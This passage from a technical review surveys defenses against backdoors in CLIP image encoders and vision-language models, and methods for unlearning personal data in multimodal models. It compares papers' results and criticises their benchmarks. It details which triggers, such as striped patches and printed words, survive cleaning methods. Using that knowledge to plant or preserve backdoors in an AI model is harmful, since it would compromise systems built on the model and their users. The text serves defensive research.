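Other researchers have since rerun CleanCLIP as a baseline, with quite different results. Two papers report tests on ViT-B/32, a small transformer version of CLIP's image encoder, using a trigger called SIG, a faint wave pattern across the picture. In one, CleanCLIP lowered the attack success rate from 91 to 48 per cent and clean accuracy by 3 points. In the other, it lowered the attack success rate from 99 to 5.5 per cent and clean accuracy by 10 points. The gap suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how much training changes the encoder.

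Singh and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP may fail on structured triggers, such as stripes or printed letters, because these survive its distortions. The distortions include random noise, so the model learns to ignore triggers that look like noise. The researchers poisoned ResNet-50 versions of CLIP with four structured triggers: a striped patch, faint stripes across the whole picture, low-contrast triangles, and the word "Watermarked". After CleanCLIP, attacks with these triggers still succeeded 42 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for the ordinary noise patch.

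To check this explanation, they added stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions. The attack success rate fell from 61.8 to 0.1 per cent for the stripes across the whole picture, but only from 42.4 to 34.6 per cent for the printed word. CleanCLIP therefore works best when the defender happens to train with distortions that resemble the trigger, although it is meant for defenders who don't know the trigger.

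Making the second term up to 1,000 times as strong didn't remove the striped patch either. A higher learning rate reduced the patch's success rate from 62.3 to 16.8 per cent but lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that the cleaning came from moving the weights away from their poisoned state, not from the self-matching term.

### Pushing the encoder away and restoring it

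Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), makes this movement the explicit aim. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned encoder and measures how far the vectors have moved from it:

S_img = average over clean images x of ‖ f(x) − f_P(x) ‖²

f is the image encoder under training and f_P the frozen poisoned one. S_txt is the same quantity for captions. With m as a threshold, training minimises

L = L_CLIP − ½ · ( [S_img ≤ m] · S_img + [S_txt ≤ m] · S_txt )

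A square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. At first, because of the minus sign, moving the encoder away from the poisoned one lowers the loss. Once both distances exceed m, only the contrastive loss is left, and training restores the match between images and captions. The threshold also avoids the problem with plain gradient ascent, which has no stopping point.

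The defender needs clean pairs but doesn't need to know the trigger. Singh and colleagues poisoned published CLIP models using about 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, and cleaned the models with 250,000 other pairs. They chose m so that PAR and CleanCLIP had about the same clean accuracy on one poisoned model, then kept that value for the other ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 models. The table gives attack success rates for ViT-B/32 in per cent. A retrieval attack succeeds if a caption with the attacker's target is among the five best matches for a triggered photograph.

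| Trigger | Classification: poisoned | After CleanCLIP | After PAR | Retrieval: poisoned | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 89.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 85.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Striped patch | 99.1 | 86.8 | 50.1 | 98.9 | 84.7 | 51.6 |
| Noise overlay | 50.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Striped overlay | 99.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Triangles | 99.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 91.5 |
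| Printed word | 99.8 | 62.9 | 37.3 | 99.8 | 55.4 | 45.4 |
| BadCLIP, a patch optimised against CLIP | 95.0 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 96.8 | 28.5 | 27.1 |

Both methods reduced clean classification accuracy from about 59 to about 55 per cent. PAR did better than the other method in every comparison, but the striped patch still triggered the backdoor half the time.

The triangle triggers matter most for a company that uses the encoder for search. PAR reduced their success rate to 15.9 per cent in classification, but they still worked 91.5 per cent of the time in retrieval. The correct caption ranked first for only 2.1 per cent of the photographs with triggers, compared with 43.4 per cent of the clean ones. Testing classification alone would have missed most of the remaining backdoor effect.

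A low attack success rate in retrieval can also hide damage. After PAR cleaned a ResNet-50 encoder poisoned with the striped overlay, the attacker's target appeared for only 5 per cent of triggered photographs. But the correct caption ranked first for just 27.9 per cent of them, compared with 44 per cent of clean photographs. Because the overlay is barely visible, this gap probably means the encoder still reacted to it.

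The defender can lower the attack success rate further by giving up more clean accuracy. For the striped patch, Singh and colleagues replaced the real image-caption pairs with 500,000 pairs whose images came from an image generator. The attack success rate in classification fell to 3.7 per cent, and clean accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Clean retrieval hardly changed, so the loss may matter less to a company that only needs search. On the large ViT-L/14 encoder, at the resolution that models like LLaVA use, PAR reduced the striped patch's success rate from 100 to 0 per cent and clean accuracy from 73.5 to 65.8 per cent. With CleanCLIP, the attack still succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time.

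Cleaning an encoder on suspicion alone can also reduce its accuracy. When the researchers applied PAR to an encoder without a backdoor, its clean accuracy fell from 59.6 to 54.3 per cent.

### Finding the poisoned pairs and unlearning them

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, start from the poisoned training data instead. (They are a different team from the one behind *Poisoned-MRAG*.) They assume that the defender runs a training platform and can inspect everything a customer trains on, but doesn't know which pairs are poisoned or what the trigger is. The defender also has a clean, published CLIP. Their method has four steps:

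1. The clean CLIP scores how well each image fits its caption. The worst-fitting 1 per cent of pairs become suspects.
2. A copy of the poisoned model trains further on the suspects to strengthen the backdoor, while ordinary contrastive training on the other pairs keeps the model from fitting the innocent suspects too well.
3. This copy scores the suspects again. The pairs that now fit best are the most likely to contain the trigger, and the defender keeps only those.
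4. The original poisoned model trains to make these images and captions less similar.

Of 500,000 training pairs, the third step keeps only about 70. Combining every image with every caption turns these into about 5,000 pairs for the last step. The token-level part of the method then adds shortened captions. To make them, it estimates how much each word or word piece contributes to the match between caption and image, and keeps only those that contribute most. It might shorten "a photo of a banana" to "banana", so that the model unlearns the link to that word without also unlearning "a photo of a".

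Liu and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B/32 with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The SSBA attack hides a different pattern in each image, and the TrojVQA attack uses triggers in both the image and the text.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 80.9% → 0.0% | 62.6% → 61.5% |
| Blended | 98.0% → 0.1% | 62.6% → 60.6% |
| SIG | 90.9% → 0.3% | 62.8% → 62.7% |
| SSBA | 66.2% → 4.3% | 62.8% → 62.2% |
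| TrojVQA | 96.2% → 0.0% | 62.5% → 62.1% |

These are very good results, but the token-level step contributes little to them. With plain gradient ascent on the same selected pairs, the attack success rate was 0.01 per cent for BadNet and 0.16 per cent for Blended. Choosing the right pairs matters much more. When the researchers used an older selection method, which included many clean pairs, BadNet's success rate rose from 80.9 to 89.6 per cent and clean accuracy fell by 11 points.

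The selection would also probably miss an attack that adds the trigger to pictures of bananas with truthful captions, because it starts with captions that don't fit their images. Liu and colleagues report no results for that attack. A company that downloads a trained encoder usually can't use the method because it doesn't have the training data.

### Subtracting a direction

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* proposes a method that first trains the backdoor further into the encoder. Let w_b be the weights of the backdoored encoder and w_bt its weights after more training on triggered images paired with the attacker's target. The difference,

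Δ = w_bt − w_b

estimates the direction in which the weights move when the model learns the backdoor. The defender then goes the opposite way from the starting point:

w_new = w_b − α · Δ

Suppose a model has three weights, (0.50, −0.20, 0.80), which become (0.50, −0.10, 0.84) after the extra training. The difference is (0.00, 0.10, 0.04). With α set to 2, the cleaned weights are (0.50, −0.40, 0.72). The first weight keeps its value because it did not change when the model learned the backdoor.

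The number α controls the strength of the removal, and the defender chooses it using a small validation set. Because the direction stays fixed, the edit cannot drift as gradient ascent does.

When the trigger is known, the method needs about 1,500 triggered examples. On the large ViT-L/14 encoder, it lowered BadCLIP's success rate from 99.97 to 0.14 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8 to 72.7 per cent. After CleanCLIP was applied to the same encoder, BadCLIP's success rate was 73.6 per cent.

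If the defender doesn't know the trigger, a tool called DECREE can guess it from clean images. It searches for the smallest pattern that makes the encoder give all images nearly the same vector. This pattern is usually much smaller for a backdoored encoder than for a clean one. For ViT-B/32, it was 14.7 per cent of the largest possible size in the clean encoder and 2.1 per cent in the one with a BadNet backdoor. The defender then adds the pattern to clean images and treats the category the encoder assigns them as the attacker's presumed target.

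The next table lists results for BadNet's noise patch on ViT-B/32, which three of the papers tested. The poisoned models differed, so only rows from the same test can be compared directly.

| Tested by | Method | What the defender used | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | CleanCLIP | 250,000 clean pairs | 89.9% → 6.4% | 59.6% → 55.1% |
| Singh and colleagues | PAR | 250,000 clean pairs | 89.9% → 0.1% | 59.6% → 55.5% |
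| Liu and colleagues | CleanCLIP | 100,000 clean pairs | 80.9% → 14.6% | 62.6% → 59.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Token-level unlearning | All training data and a clean CLIP | 80.9% → 0.0% | 62.6% → 61.5% |
| *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* | CleanCLIP | 100,000 clean pairs | 84.5% → 4.1% | 61.7% → 51.4% |
| *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* | Subtraction, known trigger | 1,500 triggered pairs | 84.5% → 0.4% | 61.7% → 59.3% |
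| *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* | Subtraction, guessed trigger | Clean data and DECREE | 84.5% → 0.3% | 61.7% → 60.3% |

The last method's weak point is guessing the trigger. DECREE doesn't detect BadCLIP, so there is nothing to subtract. With SIG, the guessed pattern made the backdoored encoder predict "television", but an unpoisoned CLIP made the same prediction. The researchers found the real target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' scores, which requires a clean copy of the model. Even on the large encoder, BadNet still worked 15 per cent of the time after subtraction with a guessed trigger.

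### Whether the backdoor is separate from the rest

Subtraction should work well if the backdoor has its own direction in the weights. Let w_0 be the encoder's weights before poisoning, c the change from clean training data and b the change from the backdoor. If the two changes are separate, a model with weights w_0 + c + b behaves like w_0 + c on clean pictures and like w_0 + b on triggered ones. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* tested this by comparing the models' predictions, which agreed over a wide range of strengths for b and c.

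Part of that agreement adds no new evidence. The researchers defined c as whatever remained after they subtracted enough of Δ to stop the attack, so w_0 + c is the cleaned model, which they had already shown handles clean pictures well. The other part is evidence, because the definition doesn't guarantee that adding b alone to the original encoder reproduces the attack.

A transfer test gives stronger support. The researchers computed Δ from a model poisoned on ImageNet and subtracted it from a model trained on CIFAR-100 with the same trigger. The BadNet attack's success rate fell from 99.9 to 0.02 per cent. It also fell from 91.2 to 1.0 per cent in a model trained on SUN397, a dataset of place photographs, with a different attack target. Δ therefore seems to capture the reaction to the trigger more than the link to a particular word. However, the same transfer to SUN397 with the Blended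 trigger lowered clean accuracy from 74.8 to 62.9 per cent, so subtracting Δ in that case must also have affected useful knowledge.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, found that the backdoor was less completely separate from the model's normal function. They mainly studied attacks that change only the adapter (the projection between the image encoder and the language model). They compared the five main directions in which training had changed a backdoored adapter with those of a cleanly trained one. Most pairs were within 30 degrees of each other, but one pair was more than 70 degrees apart. Removing the component along that backdoored direction reduced the attack success rate to zero. The attack seldom worked when only that component was kept, which showed that the backdoor also needed directions that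 the model used for its normal task.

A defender can therefore disable a backdoor by removing one part of it, even if the rest is mixed up with ordinary knowledge. This doesn't imply that a single direction controls the backdoor and nothing else.

The BadMerging attack optimises its patch so that the backdoor survives when someone combines the weights of several models. Subtraction still cut its success rate to 0.14 per cent, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. BadNet, which uses an ordinary patch, was harder to remove from ConvNeXt, a convolutional encoder. On SUN397, subtraction reduced its success rate from almost 100 to 5.1 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 77.0 to 67.5 per cent.

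The paper on subtraction doesn't include the structured triggers that defeated CleanCLIP, so they would be a useful next test. A backdoor triggered by a printed word may be especially difficult to remove, because it could share weights with the ability to recognise words, which an encoder needs for ordinary photographs of signs and notices. A company stamp or logo might cause the same problem. Noise patches can't test this conjecture, because an encoder has little other use for them.

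In the subtraction experiments, the attackers also started from a clean, fully trained encoder and added the backdoor by fine-tuning. A backdoor that an encoder learned during its original training might be harder to separate from everything else it learned.

### What cleaning changes in the larger system

Cleaning the encoder, like any change to a document encoder, makes the stored image vectors out of date. With PAR, the old vectors can't be kept even temporarily, because comparing new query vectors with them would probably give meaningless rankings. The threshold m was 2.15, and for vectors of length 1, a squared distance of 2.15 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −0.08. On average, an image's new vector is therefore roughly at right angles to its old one.

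The company may also have to retrain the generator's adapter, which learned to convert the old encoder's features and may not work with the new ones. Poisoned data used in the retraining could install a new backdoor even if the encoder is clean. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, the attackers changed only the adapter, so cleaning or replacing the encoder would not have removed those backdoors.

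Yang and colleagues' remedy, OrthoPurify, works on the adapter. The defender trains the original adapter on a few clean examples for 2 to 16 steps, which is enough to show the directions of normal training. The defender then removes any direction in the suspect adapter that doesn't match. This requires the original weights but no knowledge of the trigger. OrthoPurify cut the success rate of six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL to nearly zero. The researchers report that it also works when the attacker has fine-tuned the image encoder.

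It is still unclear whether cleaning an encoder on its own also makes the systems built on it safe. No 2026 study appears to have cleaned a CLIP encoder and then tested a multimodal model or an image retriever that uses it, though such work may exist. Singh and colleagues' retrieval results come closest, but their attack success rates are for retrieving captions with a triggered photograph, while in the travel example a text question has to retrieve a triggered photograph from the store.

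In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to help clean other image classifiers and found that a backdoor in CLIP did not pass to the repaired classifier. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to multimodal models, because the classifier learned from CLIP's predictions, while a multimodal model contains the encoder itself.

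If a company's encoder is supposed to be a copy of a published one, the company can compare its weights with the official ones before trying to clean it. If they differ for no known reason, installing the official version is better than cleaning the copy, because cleaning reduces accuracy. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that the official encoder learned from poisoned web data, because both copies would contain it.

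## Unlearning knowledge in models that take images and text

Suppose the company also fine-tuned its multimodal assistant on staff profiles with portraits, and a departing employee asks the company to remove what the model learned about her. The model should no longer retain facts such as the town where she lives, and this time no attacker or trigger is involved. A user can ask where she lives by typing her name or by uploading her photograph.

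### Two routes to one fact

When a user types the woman's name, the language model produces the town without using the image encoder or projection. When a user uploads her photograph, those two components first turn it into vectors, from which the language model has to recognise her. If the model stores the town once and retrieves it from both the name and the face, erasing the town stops the model from producing it for either input, while erasing the recognition stops it only for the photograph. But fine-tuning on questions about portraits may also teach the model to link the face directly to the town, in which case removing either the name's link to the town or the face's leaves the other in place.

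*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the text and image routes are at least partly separate. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on profiles of invented people, then located the neurons that mattered most for text questions and for questions with a photograph. Editing only the photograph neurons lowered accuracy on photograph questions about the people to be forgotten from 39.2 to 32.0 per cent and left accuracy on text questions at 49.6 per cent. Editing only the text neurons lowered accuracy to 41.6 per cent on text questions and 36.0 per cent on photograph questions. Editing both sets lowered accuracy to below 10 per cent on both kinds of question, a far larger drop than the two single edits would suggest. Perhaps each set can partly make up for the loss of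 the other.

Researchers disagree about whether unlearned knowledge usually remains accessible through photographs or through text. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that unlearning with photograph questions removed facts from answers about photographs but left much of the same knowledge available through text. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, found the reverse with the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the same invented people. Gradient ascent on photograph questions lowered accuracy on those questions by 2.6 percentage points and accuracy on text questions by 5.9.

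Li and colleagues found that two unlearning methods mostly affected different kinds of question on LLaVA. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, mostly affected text questions. KL minimisation, which replaces the ordinary training with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set, mostly affected photograph questions. If a model no longer reveals the knowledge when asked one kind of question, the company therefore can't infer that it won't reveal it when asked the other.

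### Whether the name should still work

Huo and colleagues set three conditions for unlearning a person. The model must fail to recognise the person in a picture, still answer unrelated questions about that picture, and keep its text-based knowledge of the person.

One of their test cases is an invented architect, Anika Graves, born in 1985. After their method was applied, the model called the woman in the photograph a marine biologist but still gave the right birth year when asked about her by name. After each of four older methods, the model still identified the woman in the photograph as an architect but gave her birth year as 1992 when asked about her by name. By the three conditions, the first result is a success and the other four are failures. All five would have failed if Graves had asked for her data to be deleted.

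Part of this dispute is about what belongs in the forget set. If it contains only portraits and questions about them, a model retrained without it could still answer questions about the person by name, using other text it was trained on, so the three conditions follow from the usual definition of unlearning. Those conditions suit a politician whose biography is public but whom an assistant shouldn't identify in a crowd. The departing employee's request also covers the text of her profile, so the model must not reveal that information when given either her photo or her name.

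Because of this disagreement, Huo and colleagues count high accuracy on text questions about forgotten people as a success, while Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count it as a failure.

### Two sets of invented people

Most of these experiments use one of two test sets. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced one, and *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the invented people in each set, then try to make it forget some of them.

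| | MLLMU-Bench | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 500 | 200 authors from TOFU |
| Questions and images | 7 questions with a portrait and 7 without, per person | 3,770 images with captions; 4,000 text questions |
| People to forget | 5, 10 or 15% | 1, 5 or 10% |
| Real people, as a control | 153 celebrities | 150 celebrities |
| Check of general ability | Two standard tests of reasoning and helpfulness | Questions about everyday pictures |

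MLLMU-Bench has multiple-choice questions, open questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. It scores answers to open questions by their word overlap with the right answer (ROUGE-L) and by a factuality rating from 1 to 10 by GPT-4o. In the fill-in-the-blank sentences, the model receives only the person's name and has to supply a detail such as the employer. A separate test set shows the forgotten people in new poses and rewords the questions, to check whether the model has forgotten the person or only one picture and wording.

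A weakness of MLLMU-Bench is that models don't learn the profiles very well. Before unlearning, LLaVA correctly answered 51.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions about the people to be forgotten and correctly filled 25.8 per cent of the blanks. Guessing would score 25 per cent on the multiple-choice questions if each had four options, so forgetting is hard to measure because accuracy can't fall far before it reaches chance.

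CLEAR adds faces to the authors in TOFU, the text-only set that Peng and colleagues used. Dontsov and colleagues matched each author with a generated face of suitable age, gender and ethnicity, then had an image generator produce pictures of that face in different scenes. Their main score combines three measures. One is ROUGE-L. Another is the probability the model gives the right answer, as a share of the total for all the options. The third, the truth ratio, starts from

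R = [ average over five wrong answers y′ of p(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|) ] / p(ŷ | x)^(1/|ŷ|)

Here x is the question, ŷ is a reworded correct answer, and |y| is the length of an answer. The exponent adjusts for length, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. The researchers rescale R so that 1 means full knowledge, then take the harmonic mean of the three measures. This mean is zero if any of them is zero, so a model that produces only gibberish scores 0.00 even if it still assigns a high probability to the right answers.

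Dontsov and colleagues also trained a "gold" model on the retain set alone. It scored 0.19 on the forget set, which is therefore the ideal forget score, and 0.51 on the retain set. The model before unlearning scored 0.35 and 0.51. In their main comparison of eleven methods, four ruined the model, which then scored 0.00 on both sets. Those forget scores were further from the ideal than the score before unlearning.

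Another measure, forget quality, is 1 minus a distance between the truth ratios of the unlearned model and those of the gold model. The model already scored 0.85 before unlearning, and no method scored higher. Either none of the methods brought the model closer to the gold model, or the measure is too coarse to show that any did.

The researchers also compared unlearning with text, with images and with both. They conclude that using both works best, but their results support this only for some methods. When they trained the model to answer "I don't know", the forget score was lowest (0.33) with both kinds of data. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer such answers to the original ones, did better with images alone (0.23) than with both (0.28). NPO with both reduced the retain score to 0.00. At least two of the three measures used image tasks, so these scores provide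 little evidence about whether the knowledge could still be reached through text.

CLEAR's results are also hard to reproduce. In one table of the paper, gradient difference applied to both kinds of data scores 0.00 on the retain set, and in another it scores 0.51. Two later papers also disagree about the effect of KL minimisation. Huo and colleagues applied it to Qwen2-VL-7B and found no change in accuracy on photograph questions, for either forgotten or retained people. Li and colleagues applied it to the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and accuracy on retained people fell from 73.4 to 9.1 per cent. Even on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which both teams used, KL minimisation lowered accuracy on retained people by 16 points in one paper and by about 1 point in the other. A ranking of methods on CLEAR may therefore depend as much on training settings as on the methods.

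### Changing only the weights that serve recognition

Huo and colleagues' method, MMUnlearner, restricts gradient ascent to selected weights. For each weight j it compares two sets of questions. F contains the photograph questions about the people to be forgotten. P contains text questions about the same people and both kinds of question about everyone else. With g_j as the gradient of the loss with respect to weight j in the original model, the rule is

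m_j = 1 if g_j(F)² / g_j(P)² ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

The squared gradient estimates how much the weight matters to a set of questions. The researchers set β to 1, so the method may use a weight for forgetting only if it matters at least as much to F as to P. If the squared gradients are 0.09 for F and 0.03 for P, the ratio is 3 and m_j is 1. If they are 0.04 and 0.08, the ratio is 0.5 and m_j is 0. Each training step then changes the weights by

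w ← w + η · m ⊙ ∇L_forget − η · ∇L_retain

where η is the step size and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first change raises the loss on the forget set, but only through the selected weights, and the second lowers the loss on the retain set through all of them. Selective Synaptic Dampening uses a similar ratio to remove poison, but it shrinks the selected weights instead of training them.

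The table gives Huo and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, as percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Method | Forgotten people, photograph | Forgotten people, text | Retained people, photograph | Retained people, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 32.2 |
| Gradient difference | 40.0 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 31.5 |
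| KL minimisation | 42.4 | 33.6 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 33.6 | 45.2 | 32.2 |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 |

MMUnlearner weakens recognition much more than the other methods and only slightly worsens answers to photograph questions about retained people. It is designed to preserve text knowledge about forgotten people, but its advantage there is small, at 34.2 per cent compared with 33.6. Its mask also draws on text questions about the forgotten people, which gave it information that the other methods lacked.

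The researchers then restricted the method to certain parts of the model. Changing only the image encoder lowered accuracy on photographs of forgotten people to 33.6 per cent, and changing only the language model and the projection lowered it to 30.4 per cent, so changing either part can impair recognition. Changing only the image encoder did more damage to recognition of other people, lowering accuracy on photographs of real celebrities from 47.4 to 38.3 per cent.

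### Switching off neurons

MANU, the method in Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper, does no training. It scores the neurons in the image and language parts of the model, then sets the weights of the highest-scoring ones to zero. For each neuron n it computes four measures of importance. The first uses the neuron's average absolute activation on inputs with a photograph, Z_photo, and on text alone, Z_text:

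I_abs = |Z_photo − Z_text| / (Z_photo + Z_text + ε)

with ε as a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The second has the same form but counts how often the activation exceeds a threshold. The third measures how widely the activations vary, and the fourth compares their squares. Let I(D, n) be the sum of the four measures on a dataset D. The score is

S_n = I(forget set, n) / (I(retain set, n) + ε)

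and MANU switches off the top α per cent of neurons. These formulas have an odd consequence. A neuron with an average activation of 0.8 on photographs and 0.2 on text has an I_abs of 0.6. A neuron with 0.8 on both has an I_abs of zero, and the second and fourth measures are also zero for any neuron that responds equally to both. But a fact that the model reaches from both the face and the name might well depend on just such neurons. Only the third measure could pick them out.

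In the MANU paper's tests, averaged over both routes, switching off 2 per cent of LLaVA's neurons lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 49.2 to 38.4 per cent on forgotten people and from 46.7 to 44.9 per cent on retained people. Switching off 10 per cent lowered the two figures to 34.8 and 34.2, so the model was no more accurate on retained people than on forgotten ones. Liu and colleagues call their work preliminary and say they have not yet found the best balance.

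### Following a path through the layers

Li and colleagues argue that scoring neurons one at a time misses how they work together. Their method, MIP-Editor, builds a path with one neuron from each layer. It does this once for text questions and once for photograph questions. Let a_1 to a_N be the normal activations of the neurons on a path and F the probability of the right answer. The score of a text path is

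score = Σ_n a_n · Σ_{k=1..m} Σ_l ∂F( (k/m)·a ) / ∂a_l

The method scores a path of neurons by raising them all together from near zero to their normal strength in m steps and adding up the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to the neurons at each step. For questions about photographs, it uses the logarithm of the probability and squares the derivatives. Trying every possible path would take far too long, so the method goes through the layers in order and adds the neuron from each layer that gives the path so far the highest score.

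It then switches off the neurons on both paths and retrains only those neurons. Part of the retraining is a version of RMU:

L = average over forget set of ‖h(x) − λ·‖h_0(x)‖·u‖² + γ · average over retain set of ‖h(x) − h_0(x)‖²

h(x) is the model's internal activation for input x at a chosen layer, h_0(x) the original model's activation, and u a random direction. The first term pushes activations for forgotten people towards a meaningless target, and the second keeps the others where they were. λ sets the length of the target and γ the weight of the second term.

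Li and colleagues compared MIP-Editor with MANU and three older methods on MLLMU-Bench, with 5 per cent of the people to be forgotten. The figures are again percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. In both columns for forgotten people, lower accuracy is better.

| Model | Method | Forgotten people, photograph | Forgotten people, text | Retained people, photograph | Retained people, text |
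|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Before unlearning | 39.2 | 49.6 | 37.7 | 47.2 |
| | Gradient difference | 32.0 | 46.4 | 32.8 | 43.2 |
| | KL minimisation | 33.6 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 42.6 |
| | NPO | 37.6 | 42.4 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| | MANU | 36.0 | 30.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| | MIP-Editor | 4.8 | 9.6 | 58.2 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before unlearning | 56.8 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| | Gradient difference | 54.4 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 49.8 |
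| | KL minimisation | 32.8 | 43.2 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| | NPO | 48.0 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 51.5 |
| | MANU | 56.0 | 48.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| | MIP-Editor | 38.4 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 47.3 |

MIP-Editor is the only method here that greatly weakens both routes on Qwen, but 4.8 per cent is suspiciously low. Random guessing would give 25 per cent with four options and 10 per cent even with ten. The edited model must therefore be systematically selecting wrong options or no longer selecting an option at all, and a model never trained on these people would do neither. The rise from 37.7 to 58.2 per cent on photographs of retained people probably comes from the retraining on the retain set, so it isn't evidence of careful removal either.

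The effect on LLaVA is smaller and looks more like forgetting. On CLEAR, MIP-Editor lowered Qwen's accuracy on photographs from 72.3 to 3.2 per cent for people it was meant to forget, but also from 73.4 to 24.1 per cent for people it was meant to remember. MANU had almost no effect on LLaVA in these tests, although its designers had reported a clear effect there.

### One hundred requests in a row

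Employees leave at different times, so the company would have to unlearn repeatedly, each time starting from a model already changed by earlier requests. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICU-BENCH* with 500 invented medical reports and 500 invented employment contracts. They sent 100 deletion requests one after another, each for seven people.

The documents appear as images, so even a model that was not trained on a contract can read a salary visible on the page. The researchers therefore also made versions with the private fields masked, which a model can answer correctly only from memory or by guessing. Each person has 16 questions, some with the full document, some with a masked one and some with text alone.

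The table gives their results, in per cent, for Qwen2-VL-7B after all 100 requests. The last column is accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about everyday pictures.

| Method | Forgotten people, document | Forgotten people, text | Retained people, document | Retained people, text | Everyday pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.1 | 93.1 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 76.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25.3 | 66.7 | 45.5 | 67.5 | 44.7 |
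| MANU | 21.8 | 45.4 | 25.2 | 44.3 | 10.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 33.3 | 38.5 | 42.7 | 46.5 | 68.0 |

After unlearning with gradient difference or MANU, the model answered text questions about forgotten and retained people about equally poorly, so these methods had damaged the model without selectively removing information about the people to be forgotten. MMUnlearner separated the two groups slightly better and kept most of the model's general ability, although on LLaVA it lowered accuracy on everyday pictures from 69.3 to 12.1 per cent. Gradient ascent had already cut Qwen's accuracy on everyday pictures to 24.3 per cent after the first unlearning request.

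Wang and colleagues also measured whether forgotten information came back. With A_b as the accuracy, on masked documents, for everyone forgotten up to the end of batch b (a batch is ten requests), they define

rebound_b = max(0, A_b − A_(b−1))

and average it over the batches. MMUnlearner's average was 5.45 percentage points after 100 requests, the highest of the methods with a valid result. MANU's was only 0.34, but its answers scored about 0.45 out of 2 for fluency, so the model was often unable to produce a readable sentence of any kind.

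The rebound measure can mislead because the group it covers grows. Suppose accuracy is 30 per cent for the first 70 people. The next 70 are harder to forget, and accuracy for them is 40 per cent. The average rises to 35 per cent, a rebound of 5 points, although accuracy for the first 70 has not changed. The researchers also followed one batch of people through the later requests, which avoids this problem. They report that earlier deletions were harder to preserve than new ones were to make.

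### False facts in the training data

The unwanted facts so far have been true, but the second half of MLLMU-Med, a medical test set from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *From Learning to Unlearning*, uses false ones, which is closer to poisoning. For the first half, they added invented names, contact details and appointment dates to 351 training examples with X-rays and other scans. For the second, they had GPT-4o write 300 wrong or outdated answers to questions about pictures of skin diseases, and checked by hand that these were plausible but false. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, on each set and then tried to remove the added material.

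The table gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the training answers (ROUGE-1, in per cent). For the forget set, the training answers are the ones the model should forget. "I don't know" tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions in the forget set and to answer the rest normally.

| Added material | Model | Forget set | Retain set | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
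| Private data | Before fine-tuning | 19.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| | After fine-tuning | 71.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 |
| | Gradient difference | 44.3 | 76.9 | 72.8 |
| | "I don't know" tuning | 25.5 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| False facts | Before fine-tuning | 32.1 | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| | After fine-tuning | 48.6 | 58.5 | 42.1 |
| | Gradient difference | 16.1 | 27.6 | 15.2 |
| | "I don't know" tuning | 48.9 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

"I don't know" tuning removed most of the private data without harming other answers, but had no effect on the false facts. Gradient difference removed the false facts along with much of what the model should have kept. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the skin pictures. The learning rate may also have contributed. They fine-tuned on the false facts at one tenth of the rate they used for private data, and if they also unlearned at that rate, the "I don't know" tuning may have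 been too weak.

Their overall score does not reflect this failure. It adds the results on the retain set and on new questions, then subtracts the result on the forget set and penalties for changes in the wrong direction. "I don't know" tuning scored highest on false facts, at 0.58, although it removed nothing. By the same formula, the model before unlearning would score 0.52.

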